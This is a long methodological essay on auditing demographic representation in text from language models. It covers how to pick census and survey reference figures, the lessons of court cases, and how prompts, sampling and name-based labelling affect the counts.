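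The raters judged 26 of the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings to be real patterns and 18 not to be, and reached no verdict on the other six. They considered the link between low income and basic schooling both real and harmful. Twelve models associated working in business, finance or law with being Jewish, which the raters considered harmful but not real. Some real patterns, such as retired people being older, seemed harmful to almost none of the raters.

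The votes on realism are opinions and cannot replace a base rate. The instructions also told the raters that a real pattern could still be harmful, which may have encouraged them to separate the two judgements. Even so, many people clearly do not think that being accurate makes a pattern acceptable. Stories that make poor characters badly educated may match the statistics, but thousands of them can still reinforce contempt for the poor. An auditor who wants to know about harm therefore has to ask about it directly.

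### A case where accuracy and equality agree

Much of the dispute disappears when the real groups do not differ. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found no systematic age gap between working men and women in American census data from 2009 onwards. They also found that workers in occupations with more women were no younger than workers in other occupations. An auditor can therefore use an age gap of zero as the reference, whether the goal is accurate ages or equal ages.

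Online media and language models depart from real-world age proportions by presenting women as younger than men. One study examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and women looked younger than men in every source. The nine language models it studied also associated women with youth. In one of them, OpenAI's early GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced, and when it rated résumés, it favoured older men.

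The researchers also ran an experiment with 459 Americans. Searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' association of women with youth and affected whom they preferred to hire. Both defenders and critics of base rates can object to that result.

Accuracy and equality agree for the workforce as a whole, but the census data do not combine age and gender for individual occupations, so this agreement can't be checked for each one. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, so accuracy and equality give slightly different references there. Google's images showed the men as older, which matches neither reference. In the celebrity pictures from the film site IMDb, actresses were 6.5 years younger than the men on average. These were their true ages, so the pictures are accurate about the people in them but misrepresent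 working women in general.

### Correct shares with stereotyped portrayals

Comparing generated text with real-world proportions shows only how often a group appears, even when the reference figures are undisputed. Mickel and colleagues examined both who appears and how the text describes them. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, all now superseded, for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations without specifying a gender. In most occupations, women outnumbered men in the generated text and exceeded their share in the 2024 labour statistics. Earlier models had mostly followed workforce stereotypes, so the researchers suspect that developers intervened. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training to confirm this.

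To compare the descriptions, they used the following method:

1. They sorted the texts by the character's gender, using pronouns and titles such as "Ms.", and collected at least 100 texts for each gender in each occupation they compared.

2. They generated a second set from prompts that did name the gender, such as a request for an engineer who is a woman.

3. In both sets, they identified the words that were significantly more typical of one gender and removed the pronouns.

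4. They measured how close the typical words from the open prompts were in meaning to the typical words for women and for men from the second set. The score is the average distance to the women's words minus the average distance to the men's, so a negative score means closer to the women's.

In every occupation and model compared, the words describing women from the open prompts were closer to those for women in the second set, and the words describing men were closer to those for men. The two groups would have had similar scores if the models had written each biography first and then assigned a gender at random. Words about empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration and advocacy were associated with women, and words about sport with men. GPT-4o-mini wrote about women more often than GPT-3.5 did, and its descriptions also followed gender more closely.

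Many readers would not accept the researchers' view that words about awards and prestige are harmful because such language can present success as a matter of individual effort. The researchers also did not compare the models' biographies with ones written by people, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerate differences already present in human writing. The results still show that raising the number of women did not make the portrayals alike. A binomial test on the number of women would have missed this, whatever reference proportion it used.

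Instructions to a model can have the same limitation. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to write diverse and inclusive characters, the models produced about as many harmful associations as they did with no instruction. Telling them to avoid stereotypical depictions reduced the number.

### Accuracy and diversity in public disputes

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. These included people of colour as Nazi soldiers (Van der Linden and colleagues) and America's Founding Fathers as Black, Asian or Indigenous (Mickel and colleagues). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests for which a range was clearly wrong. According to Raghavan, the model had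 also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people. He said that someone who asks for a Black teacher, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. He did not say what proportions that range should have, so an auditor could not derive a reference from his account.

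The historical pictures are also an exception to the rule that a proportion applies only to a collection. All of the Founding Fathers were white men, so a single picture that shows one of them as anything else is an error. A single picture of a software developer cannot be wrong in this way, because developers belong to many demographic groups. The episode is therefore good evidence that context should not be ignored, but it does little to show that generated developers should match the workforce.

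President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites the same kind of picture as a reason for action. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also describes the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output as a problem. The order applies to government purchases, not to what companies sell to the public. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

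The order puts more weight on accuracy than Google did, but it does not make labour statistics the standard for invented people. It requires truthfulness when users ask for factual information or analysis, and a request for a story about a developer is neither. It also allows judgements that the user has asked for or can readily see. A target that the user declares, as in Nizam and Davis's system, would therefore be easier to defend under the order than a model developer's hidden adjustment towards the same proportions.

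## Finding a census or survey figure that fits the prompt

After choosing a real-world share as the reference, an auditor has to find a published figure for it, and several may seem to fit the same prompt. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 tables, 36.2% of American software developers are Asian. Another official survey puts developers in a broader group that includes programmers and web designers, which is about 33% Asian. Both figures are correct, but only the first matches a prompt for a software developer.

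### Seven checks on a figure

1. Identify the population. The prompt may call for residents, people who hold a job, people who have just entered it, or patients. Women's share of newly qualified doctors can be well above their share of all doctors, because many older doctors trained when medical schools admitted few women. A prompt for "a doctor" calls for the share of all doctors.

2. Match the place. A prompt that names no country leaves the auditor to guess. Contreras collected both American and worldwide figures for the jobs in his image audit. Men's average share of the male-dominated jobs was 81% in the United States and 85% worldwide, so the choice mattered little there. It matters far more for race, since American racial categories make little sense in most other countries.

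3. Match the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives Hispanic workers 14.5% of American jobs in 2011. By 2023 they had 18.8%. In an audit of 1,000 texts, a model that matched the 2011 figure exactly would differ significantly from the 2023 one. The newest figure can have its own problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its 2025 averages leave out October and are not strictly comparable with earlier years.

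4. Match the age range. American labour statistics start at age 16, opinion surveys usually start at 18, and a census includes babies. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, 1.6% of all adults were transgender or non-binary, compared with about 5% of adults under 30. A prompt for a college student calls for the younger group.

5. Compare the category definitions. The broader group that includes software developers comes from the American Community Survey, and Census Reporter's *Table B24010* lists the job codes it covers. Software developers are a little over three quarters of the workers in it. Job titles cause similar trouble: a "chef" and a "cook" have separate rows in the official tables, and a story may use either word for the same person.

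6. Read the survey question. In polls by Gallup during 2024, 43% of American adults called themselves independents. When interviewers asked those people which party they leaned towards, most named one, and only about a tenth of all adults remained unattached. An auditor who counts the politics of generated characters could defend either figure, but the model must have had the same options as the people in the poll.

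7. Check the size of the survey cell, meaning the number of people behind one entry in a table. The American Community Survey's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) includes an estimate of 497 workers for one small category of nurses, with a margin of error of 582. That entry is useless as a reference.

Official agencies withhold some of their least reliable figures, but not all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table uses dashes only for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. Actors, at exactly 50,000, are included in the 2023 table, with an Asian share of 0.0%. Asian American actors exist, but the survey did not reach enough of them to register. If an auditor used this zero as the reference proportion, any model that wrote even one Asian actor would fail the test, because a true rate of zero would make that output impossible.

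Even a sound survey figure has some sampling error, which the basic binomial test ignores.

### What the main American sources measure

Five sources supply most of the reference figures for American prompts.

| Source | Whom it covers | What an auditor can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| US census | Everyone living in the country, every ten years | Residents by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin |
| American Community Survey | People at about 3.5 million addresses a year | Jobs, education and income, including local figures |
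| Current Population Survey | People in about 60,000 households a month | National shares for detailed occupations |
| Pew surveys | Samples of adults | Religion, politics, social attitudes |
| Gallup polls | Samples of adults | Party, ideology, sexual orientation |

The decennial census no longer asks about jobs, so it can supply a reference for "a person in Texas" but not for "a plumber in Texas". For the plumber, the auditor needs the American Community Survey, which is better than the Current Population Survey for a single state or city because it is much larger. For the whole country, the Current Population Survey usually has the more detailed list of occupations, and most audits of job prompts use an annual table drawn from it.

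Both surveys' occupation tables cover only civilian workers, so they leave out soldiers on active duty. Figures for a prompt about "a soldier" must come from the Department of Defense.

Federal law bars the Census Bureau from requiring anyone to state their religion, so auditors who count Christians or Buddhists in generated text turn to Pew or Gallup. These organisations interview far fewer people than the government. Their national figures are reliable to within a few percentage points, but figures on the politics of a small group, such as Asian American Buddhists, may depend on a few dozen answers.

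### Two court cases about the choice of population

American judges had to choose reference populations long before anyone audited a language model. In two 1977 decisions, the Supreme Court used the same arithmetic as the binomial test, and in one of them, whether the gap was significant depended on which population the Court used for comparison.

In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a man convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county had kept Mexican-Americans off its grand juries. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, and 339 of them (39%) were Mexican-American. The 1970 census put the Mexican-American share of the county's population at 79.1%, so random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican-Americans.

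The Court measured the gap in standard deviations. For a count of this kind, one standard deviation is the square root of n × p0 × (1 − p0), which here is the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12 people. The shortfall of 349 people was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that for large samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

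Chief Justice Burger reasonably objected in dissent that the county's population was the wrong comparison, because it included children, non-citizens and people who could not read, none of whom could serve. The majority responded in a footnote by narrowing the population to residents aged 25 or over with some schooling. Mexican-Americans were 65% of that group, which lowers the expected number to about 566 and the gap to about 16 standard deviations. That gap is still far too large to attribute to chance.

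It made all the difference in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The federal government accused a suburban district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. In the two school years after the employment discrimination law began to cover public employers, the district had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. The justices had two possible labour pools in front of them:

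| Labour pool | Black share of teachers | Expected among 405 hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |
| The county and the city together | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |

Chance could explain the shortfall if the city is left out of the pool, but the shortfall is far too large to be chance if the city is included. The city's schools were trying to keep their teaching staff half Black, which may have drawn in teachers who would otherwise have applied to the suburbs. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which pool was right.

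The justices also rejected two comparisons that an auditor could easily make by mistake. The trial judge had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, but pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. The district's whole staff included people hired before the law applied, so the justices treated recent hires as the relevant group. For a prompt about "a newly hired teacher", an auditor would likewise have to use figures for recent hires rather than all teachers.

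Court cases about hiring are only a partial guide to choosing a population for comparison with generated text. An employer chooses among people who could take the job, which gives a court a reason to prefer one labour pool to another. Generated profiles have no applicants, so an auditor can rely only on the wording of the prompt and the purpose of the audit. Two auditors can therefore reasonably pick different populations for the same texts.

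### Hispanic workers in two columns

Part of the White shortfall that van der Linden and colleagues reported comes from double counting in the labour statistics, which count many Hispanic workers as White too. The audited models could list several labels for a person, but fewer than 1% of the profiles had more than one.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity*, most of the bureau's tables count Hispanic people in the race groups and also show them separately. The percentages therefore add up to more than 100. In 2023, American workers were 76.5% White, 12.8% Black, 6.9% Asian and 18.8% Hispanic, a total of 115%.

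Suppose a model reproduced this workforce perfectly but labelled every Hispanic worker only as Hispanic. About 89% of Hispanic workers are White, so the White share would fall by 0.89 × 18.8, or about 17 percentage points, to just under 60%. An audit against the official 76.5% would then report a large shortfall of White workers, caused entirely by the labelling. As a rough check, a table from the CDC, the American public health agency, counts Hispanic workers only once, and 58.5% of the workers in it are White and not Hispanic.

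If the 41 occupations that van der Linden and colleagues chose resembled the whole workforce, double counting would explain about 17 points of their 31-point average shortfall, leaving about 14 unexplained.

Their own averages suggest a slightly smaller effect. When every profile has exactly one of the four labels, the model's shares add up to 100%. The four average gaps (−31, −9, +17 and +12) add up to −11, so the official shares must add up to 111%, compared with 115% for the whole workforce. After allowing for workers who belong to none of the four groups, this implies that double counting explains about 13 points of the White shortfall. By either estimate, roughly half of the reported gap is probably an artefact of the categories, and the rest is a real difference between the profiles and the workforce.

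The effect varies greatly between occupations:

- Housekeepers are 74.0% White and 51.9% Hispanic in the official table. Gemini made almost all of them Hispanic, so its White share was about 74 points too low. Double counting accounts for roughly 46 of those points.
- Biologists are 84.6% White and 5.4% Hispanic. Mistral's White share was 84 points too low, and double counting can explain at most 5 of them. Mistral wrote nearly every biologist as Asian.

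The official Hispanic share already includes Hispanic people of every race, so double counting does not explain the excess of Hispanic workers. The Hispanic share of Gemini's housekeepers is 48 percentage points above the official share, regardless of how the auditor treats the White column.

Van der Linden and colleagues also report a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity", with gaps of 10 to 40 points depending on the occupation. They calculated the real share of multi-race workers by adding the four official percentages and subtracting 100. For cooks, that is 69.1 + 17.2 + 7.0 + 39.6 − 100, or about 33%. They concluded that a third of cooks have more than one racial or ethnic label and that the models gave almost no cooks more than one.

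Their appendix says that Hispanic workers who also report a race account for most of this figure, but the bureau's notes imply that they account for all of it. The bureau puts people who report two or more races in a separate group and leaves them out of the White, Black and Asian totals, so nobody appears in two race columns. The 33% measures the share of cooks who are Hispanic and also belong to one of the three race groups, not the share who have, for instance, one Black and one White parent.

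People of two or more races make up about 2% of the American labour force. A model that never wrote a mixed-race worker would underrepresent them by about 2 percentage points on average, which is still an omission but a far smaller one than the paper suggests.

An auditor can avoid the problem by using a reference with groups that do not overlap. The Census Bureau publishes separate job tables for Hispanic workers and for non-Hispanic White workers, though only for broad occupation groups. The auditor can instead ask the model two questions, one about Hispanic origin and one about race, as the government does. This matches the detailed occupation tables exactly, but it also changes the prompt, and a model that has to state a race for every Hispanic character may write different characters.

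### Patients and disease figures

Reference figures are harder to find for medical audits because no agency publishes a single table of patients by disease, sex and race. Auditors have to combine figures from separate studies, which may cover different years, places and kinds of patient.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers asked for short patient cases (vignettes) for 18 medical conditions in the United States. They used ten wordings of the prompt and ran each one 100 times per condition, which gave 36,000 vignettes across the two models. They reused the American disease figures from an earlier audit of GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues as their reference. The table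 shows the median deviation across the 18 conditions, in percentage points.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +44 | +31 |
| White patients | −8 | −21 |
| Hispanic patients | −14 | −9 |
| Asian patients | −5 | −4 |
| Women | −27 | −23 |

The racial mix differed significantly from the reference for every condition in both models. With a thousand vignettes per condition, even small gaps can be significant, so the researchers also set a threshold of 20 points for a gap that matters in practice. At least one racial group had a gap above that threshold in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

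Errors in the reference figures would affect some of these results more than others. To remove o3-mini's excess of Black patients, the published figures would have to be wrong by more than 40 points, in the same direction, for half the conditions, which is hard to believe. The White and Hispanic deviations are less certain. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that they treated "Hispanic" as a race. If some of the underlying disease studies also counted Hispanic patients as White, part of the White shortfall is the same artefact as in the labour statistics.

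The researchers also read the written reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes. It often justified a patient's race on the grounds that the disease was "more prevalent in" that group, without giving figures. This confuses a group's risk with its share of patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans, who are about 13% of the population, as among everyone else. Black patients would then be about 31% of all cases. A writer who always picks the highest-risk group would make every patient Black, even though the claim about prevalence is true. Twenty vignettes are too few to establish that this confusion caused the excess, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

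#### Diagnosed cases and true prevalence

Many disease figures count only people whom a doctor has diagnosed. Others come from surveys that test a sample of the population, so they also include people who do not know they are ill. People can have high blood pressure without knowing it, for example, because it often has no symptoms.

A group's share of diagnosed cases can differ from its share of true cases. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people with a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 800 people in the first group and 500 in the second, where fewer people can afford to see a doctor. The second group has half of the true cases but only 38% of the diagnosed ones. If an auditor uses diagnosed cases as the reference, a model that repeats this inequality in access to care will pass the test.

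Diagnosed cases are still the right reference for some prompts. A request for "a patient attending a diabetes clinic" describes someone with a diagnosis, so the 38% fits. A teaching case in which students must diagnose the disease describes someone without a diagnosis, so true prevalence is the better choice, if anyone has measured it.

In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated 140,000 artificial health records with seven small open models and compared them with American figures for 20 diseases, each from a different publication. These reference figures appear to differ widely in coverage. The figure for high blood pressure represents about 152 million people, evidently an estimate for the whole country. The one for lupus represents 33,145 people, far below the usual national estimates of around 200,000, so it probably comes from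 a regional registry or a particular set of medical records.

A partial count may be good enough for studying sex. Women are 89% of the lupus cases in that reference and about nine in ten in most other sources. A partial count is less reliable for race, because the racial mix of patients depends heavily on where the records come from. The most extreme results would still hold after almost any correction to the reference. For example, one version of Meta's Llama 2 described 95.7% of patients with high blood pressure as men, compared with 52.2% in the reference.

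#### British patients and the census

Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two older OpenAI models to generate 250 simulated patients each, to see whether medical schools could use such patients for teaching. The prompts specified patients in the United Kingdom. Men were 64.7% of one set and 92.8% of the other. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56.

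The reference was the 2021 census of England and Wales, which fails several of the checks:

- The place does not match. Scotland and Northern Ireland have about 11% of the UK's people, and the census figures leave them out.
- The population is residents, but the prompt asked for patients. Older people see doctors more often than young adults do, so a realistic set of patients would be older than the country as a whole.
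- The totals disagree. The age and ethnicity tables describe 59.6 million people and the sex table describes 60.9 million, so the sex figures must come from another source or year.

A closer-fitting reference population would still show bias in the models' output. Women are 51% of the population in the sex table, and adding Scotland or changing the year would barely change that. The models wrote no one aged 60 or older, a group that makes up about a quarter of residents. Using patients as the reference would widen that gap. Leaving out children and young adults, on the grounds that a simulated patient is usually an adult, would raise the missing group's share to about a third.

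The ethnicity result depends more on which groups are compared and how ethnicity is estimated. One model's patients were 74.4% White British, exactly the share in the 2021 census, but none were Asian or Black. The researchers estimated ethnicity from names with a tool built on the 2011 census, so the labels were based on older data than the reference figures.

#### Chinese models and national health surveys

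Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models then on sale, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They requested 9,000 patient cases for high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B and kept the 8,289 that were set in China and had all the necessary details. They compared the patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance with proportions from national surveys of each disease.

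The researchers found no national figures for the income of hepatitis B patients, or for the insurance status of patients with hepatitis B or diabetes, so they left those comparisons out. This was better than using figures for the general population.

Some of the reference figures look hard to compare with each other. People with little education were 79.5% of the patients with high blood pressure but only 45.5% of those with diabetes. Both diseases become more common with age and often occur together, so the 34-point difference may reflect differences between the surveys more than differences between the patients. The surveys could have covered different ages or years, or defined "low education" differently.

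An auditor can compare models with each other even when the reference figure is doubtful, because that comparison doesn't use it. For high blood pressure, members of ethnic minorities were 10.3% of patients in the national survey, 20.2% in Qwen's cases, 1.5% in Ernie's and 0% in Baichuan's. If the true share were 8% or 14%, each model's deviation from it would change, but the differences between the models would not.

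### Groups without a published figure

Some groups are missing from official tables. The Current Population Survey records workers as men or women, so van der Linden and colleagues could not test how often models portray workers as non-binary. Docking and colleagues had no category for non-binary, transgender, Native American or multiracial patients.

An opinion survey can sometimes fill the gap, but its categories need the same care. Mickel and colleagues used 1.6% for non-binary Americans, which matches Pew's 2022 figure for transgender and non-binary adults combined. If Pew is their source, 1.6% is too high for non-binary people alone, and it covers all adults rather than people in a particular job.

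The annual occupation table also lacks figures for combinations of groups. It gives the share of women and the share of Black workers in each job but not the share of Black women, so van der Linden and colleagues left such combinations out. Multiplying the two shares is accurate only if women make up the same share of Black workers as of all workers in the job. In computer and mathematical jobs in 2023, women were about 27% of workers and Black people 9.2%, so multiplying would put Black women at about 2.5%.

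Multiplying the share of women by the share of Black workers is accurate only if sex and race are unrelated within the occupation, and in computer and mathematical jobs they are related. Based on a Bureau of Labor Statistics table that breaks down broad job groups by race and sex together, about 204,000 of the 6.5 million people in these jobs, or 3.1%, were Black women. The multiplied figure is about a fifth too low. Census Reporter's *Table B24010I* offers a similar breakdown for Hispanic men and women. These tables cover only broad job groups, so they can supply a reference for "a Black woman who works with computers" among all such workers, but not for Black women among software developers.

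Where no figure exists, the auditor can still report the count. "None of 10,000 profiles described a non-binary person" is informative without a test.

### Papers that name no population

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. More than a third of those papers did not define the population their findings applied to, and most of the others studied only the United States.

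The omissions also make favourable findings harder to trust. In 29% of the papers, researchers concluded that models represented people well. Of those papers, 35% did not specify the gender categories used and 47% did not specify the racial ones. Among the papers that did list their categories, fewer than half included marginalised groups. A model may represent men and women accurately and still leave out everyone else, and readers cannot tell whether this happened if a paper does not list its categories. Sen and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate how representative the models are. The review covers studies of simulated opinions and behaviour as well as counts of characters, so the exact percentages may not hold for audits of generated text alone.

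### Asking a language model for the reference

Contreras did define his population, but he took the unusual step of asking four language models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, to look up the percentage of men in each of his 75 jobs. They returned about three American estimates per job on average, mostly attributed to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and he used the median. For one job they found no American figure.

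He checked the estimates by measuring how much the models disagreed. The average standard deviation was about 4 percentage points for the American figures and about 5 for the worldwide figures.

Agreement among the models is weak evidence of accuracy. They learned from much of the same text, so they may share an outdated figure, a mistaken idea of a job, or a stereotype. A shared stereotype is a particular worry when the figures are meant to reveal stereotypes in other AI systems. Any spread is also a warning sign, since four people who copied the same row of the same official table would not disagree by 4 points.

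The damage to his main results is probably small. Contreras used the figures mainly to confirm that men held most of his male-dominated jobs and women most of his female-dominated ones, and the averages of 81% and 17% men leave plenty of room for error. Individual jobs could still be misclassified. One of the "male-dominated" jobs was only 51.5% male by his own figures, so an error of 4 points could mean that most of its workers were women.

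An auditor can reasonably use a language model to help find the right table. The auditor should then open the table, copy the figure, and record the row, the year and the notes beneath the table so that someone else can repeat all seven checks.

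## Generating the texts and classifying the people in them

An auditor with a sound reference proportion can still get a misleading count of women developers. The observed proportion depends on what the prompt asks for, how the auditor samples the answers, and how a reader or a program decides who in each text is a woman.

### Stories, profiles and multiple-choice answers

The auditor can ask the model for an open story, a profile with a field for each attribute, or an answer chosen from a lettered list. The list takes the least computation because the model only has to produce a letter, and for many models the auditor can read each letter's probability without sampling.

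Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) that this format can fail badly. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million people. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A.

One of their illustrations asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. When "yes" was answer A, A had a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When "no" was answer A, A had a probability of 0.80 and B 0.15. If each pair is rescaled to add up to 100%, swapping the two answer lines in the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 88% to 16%. The order of the answers also determined whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

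The researchers corrected for this by averaging over all the orders, which gives 52% in the illustration. After the correction, models trained only to predict text gave nearly equal probabilities to all the answers to every question. Models tuned to follow instructions varied more but were mostly no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions. A good match on one question is weak evidence, because a model that splits every question equally will match the population on sex by accident.

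These models are old, and newer ones may be less influenced by an option's letter. Shuffling the options takes almost no effort, so an auditor who uses this format should still do it.

A short test would still be useful if it predicted what a model writes at length. Lum, Anthis and colleagues checked this for 40 occupations in *Bias in Language Models* (2025). Their short test compared the probabilities of male and female words following a fragment such as "accountant is". They then had models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English, all about people in the same occupations. They scored each model on how far it was from an equal split, how much it favoured men overall, and how closely it matched each job's majority gender.

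The models' ranking on the short test barely predicted their ranking on the longer texts. The rank correlation averaged 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings on the three kinds of longer text were also only weakly correlated with each other, with averages from 0.04 to 0.18.

However, the researchers could run the short test on only seven of their nine models. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relation remains possible. Even so, given this result, anyone who wants to use a short test as a substitute should first show that it is a valid one. Le Jeune and colleagues also favor open stories because recent models have saturated the well-known template tests.

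Requests for structured profiles need some care. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" with fields such as gender, ethnicity and occupation, and collected 10,000 profiles per model after removing duplicates. The design is reasonable for their purpose, which was to measure how strongly attributes such as gender and occupation are associated.

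An auditor who wants to compare a group's share of the generated profiles with a reference proportion should avoid asking for "diverse" profiles, because an ordinary user may not request such a mix. The auditor should also avoid generating profiles in batches of 20, because the model can adjust later profiles to earlier ones. Removing duplicates can change the shares drastically. If 100 profiles contain the same man 60 times and 40 different women, women make up 40% before duplicates are removed and 98% after.

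### Wording, settings and versions

An auditor who uses a single fixed prompt knows exactly what the result applies to, but the result may depend on incidental details of the prompt's wording. Lum and colleagues rewrote their prompts in ten ways for each kind of text, for example by replacing "child" with "young person". The scores varied much more between versions of the short test than between versions of a longer request.

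Details such as a story's setting can also affect the results of longer requests. In *Neutrality Bites*, six models continued a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. The models left the animal's gender unspecified in 52% of the stories set on a farm and 66% of those set at a river.

The auditor should write several versions of the prompt in advance, generate the same number of texts from each version, with each text in a new conversation, and report the demographic shares for each version. If 20% of the people in texts from ten prompts are women, each prompt may have produced about 20% women, or two may have produced only women and the other eight none.

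Temperature matters most at the extremes. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so 50 requests produce nearly the same profile 50 times. A model that would write 20% women under ordinary sampling might then write none. Within the ordinary range, the evidence is mixed. *Neutrality Bites* tried up to three temperatures per model and, unlike Gadhia and colleagues, found little effect on gender. The default setting is usually the best choice because most users get it. Cao and colleagues report that the GPT-5 models accept only their default temperature of 1.

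A result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In the animal stories, GPT-4o made 40% of the characters male and the later GPT-5.1 made 65% male. Cao and colleagues found that some associations weakened in one release and returned in a later one, so an auditor cannot assume that a newer model is more balanced. An auditor should record the exact version, the settings and the dates of collection, since "ChatGPT" could refer to dozens of systems.

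### Labelling by stated attribute, pronoun or name

A stated attribute is the most direct evidence, but the auditor may still have to merge labels, because a model that fills in the ethnicity field freely can write "Latina", "Hispanic" or "Mexican American". Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to merge such terms and had people check the result. Keeping the original terms lets other researchers group them differently.

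Pronouns usually reveal gender in stories, so the simplest method is to count them. Lum and colleagues labelled a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, labelled the rest female, and dropped texts that had none. This can go wrong when a story has several characters. A bedtime story about a girl and her grandfather, for example, may contain more instances of "he" than "she".

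Coreference resolution avoids that mistake by working out which person each pronoun refers to. *Neutrality Bites* used a program for this and compared its labels with the researchers' own on 200 stories. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.95. But only about 2% of the animals in the study were female, so a random 200 stories would contain four or five of them, too few to show how well the program finds the rarest group.

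Pronouns give no information about race, and short stories seldom state it. Auditors then have to rely on names, which are much weaker evidence because a name such as Joy could belong to someone of any race.

### Half a million stories with no identity in the prompt

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) makes the most extensive use of names. The researchers collected 500,000 stories between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all since replaced. They followed it with a two-page abstract in 2025 and a longer version, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, which repeats the main figures.

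The prompts asked for stories of at most 100 words about Americans at school, at work or in personal relationships, and never mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Each of the 50 scenarios had two forms. The neutral form might ask for "an American student who excels in science class". The other form introduced unequal roles, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times at its default settings.

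The researchers extracted names and gendered words with a version of ChatGPT 3.5 that they had trained on 150 stories they labelled by hand. They then linked first names to race using Florida's voter records, which cover 27.4 million people who reported their own race. White people make up 63.9% of Florida's voters and 59.3% of Americans in the census figures. The researchers rejected a file of mortgage applicants because 82.3% of them were White.

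#### One name through fractional counting

In the Florida records, 72.3% of the people named Maria are Latino. The name appears 550 times in the neutral school stories. A labeller that assigns each name to its most likely group would count 550 Latino characters. Fractional counting multiplies 550 by 0.723 and counts 398, then divides the other 152 among the remaining groups according to their shares of Florida's Marias. A group's overall share is the average of these fractions over all characters:

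share of a group = (sum of the group's fraction for each character's name) ÷ (number of characters)

This avoids a systematic error. Many Black Americans have names that are more common among White people, and a rule that assigns each person to the most likely group for their name would count all of them as White.

The method assumes that characters named Maria have a similar racial and ethnic makeup to people named Maria in Florida, which is doubtful for fiction. It also pulls every result away from 0% and 100%. In the records, 88.0% of people named John are White, so a model that called every character John would be scored as 88% White and 12% other groups, even if every reader pictured a White man. This matters here because the models used so few names. Sarah and John together appear 17,614 times in the 75,000 neutral school stories.

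#### The representation ratio

Shieh and colleagues report their results as a representation ratio:

representation ratio = observed share ÷ census share

A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Women make up 32% of the example's developers and 20% of the workforce, so their ratio would be 1.6. The researchers compared characters with the whole American population, even for prompts about jobs.

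| Group in the neutral stories | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| White characters | 1.25 (school) to 1.34 (work) |
| Racial minorities | 0.22 to 0.66, depending on group and setting |
| Women | 1.07 |
| Non-binary characters | 0.10 |
| Couples of two women | 0.28 |

The ratio makes the omission of small groups easier to see than a difference in percentage points does. For a group that is 1% of the population, a ratio of 0.22 is a gap of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial. However, the maximum ratio depends on the group's share of the population. It is about 1.7 for White people (100% divided by 59.3%), but could be 50 or more for a small group.

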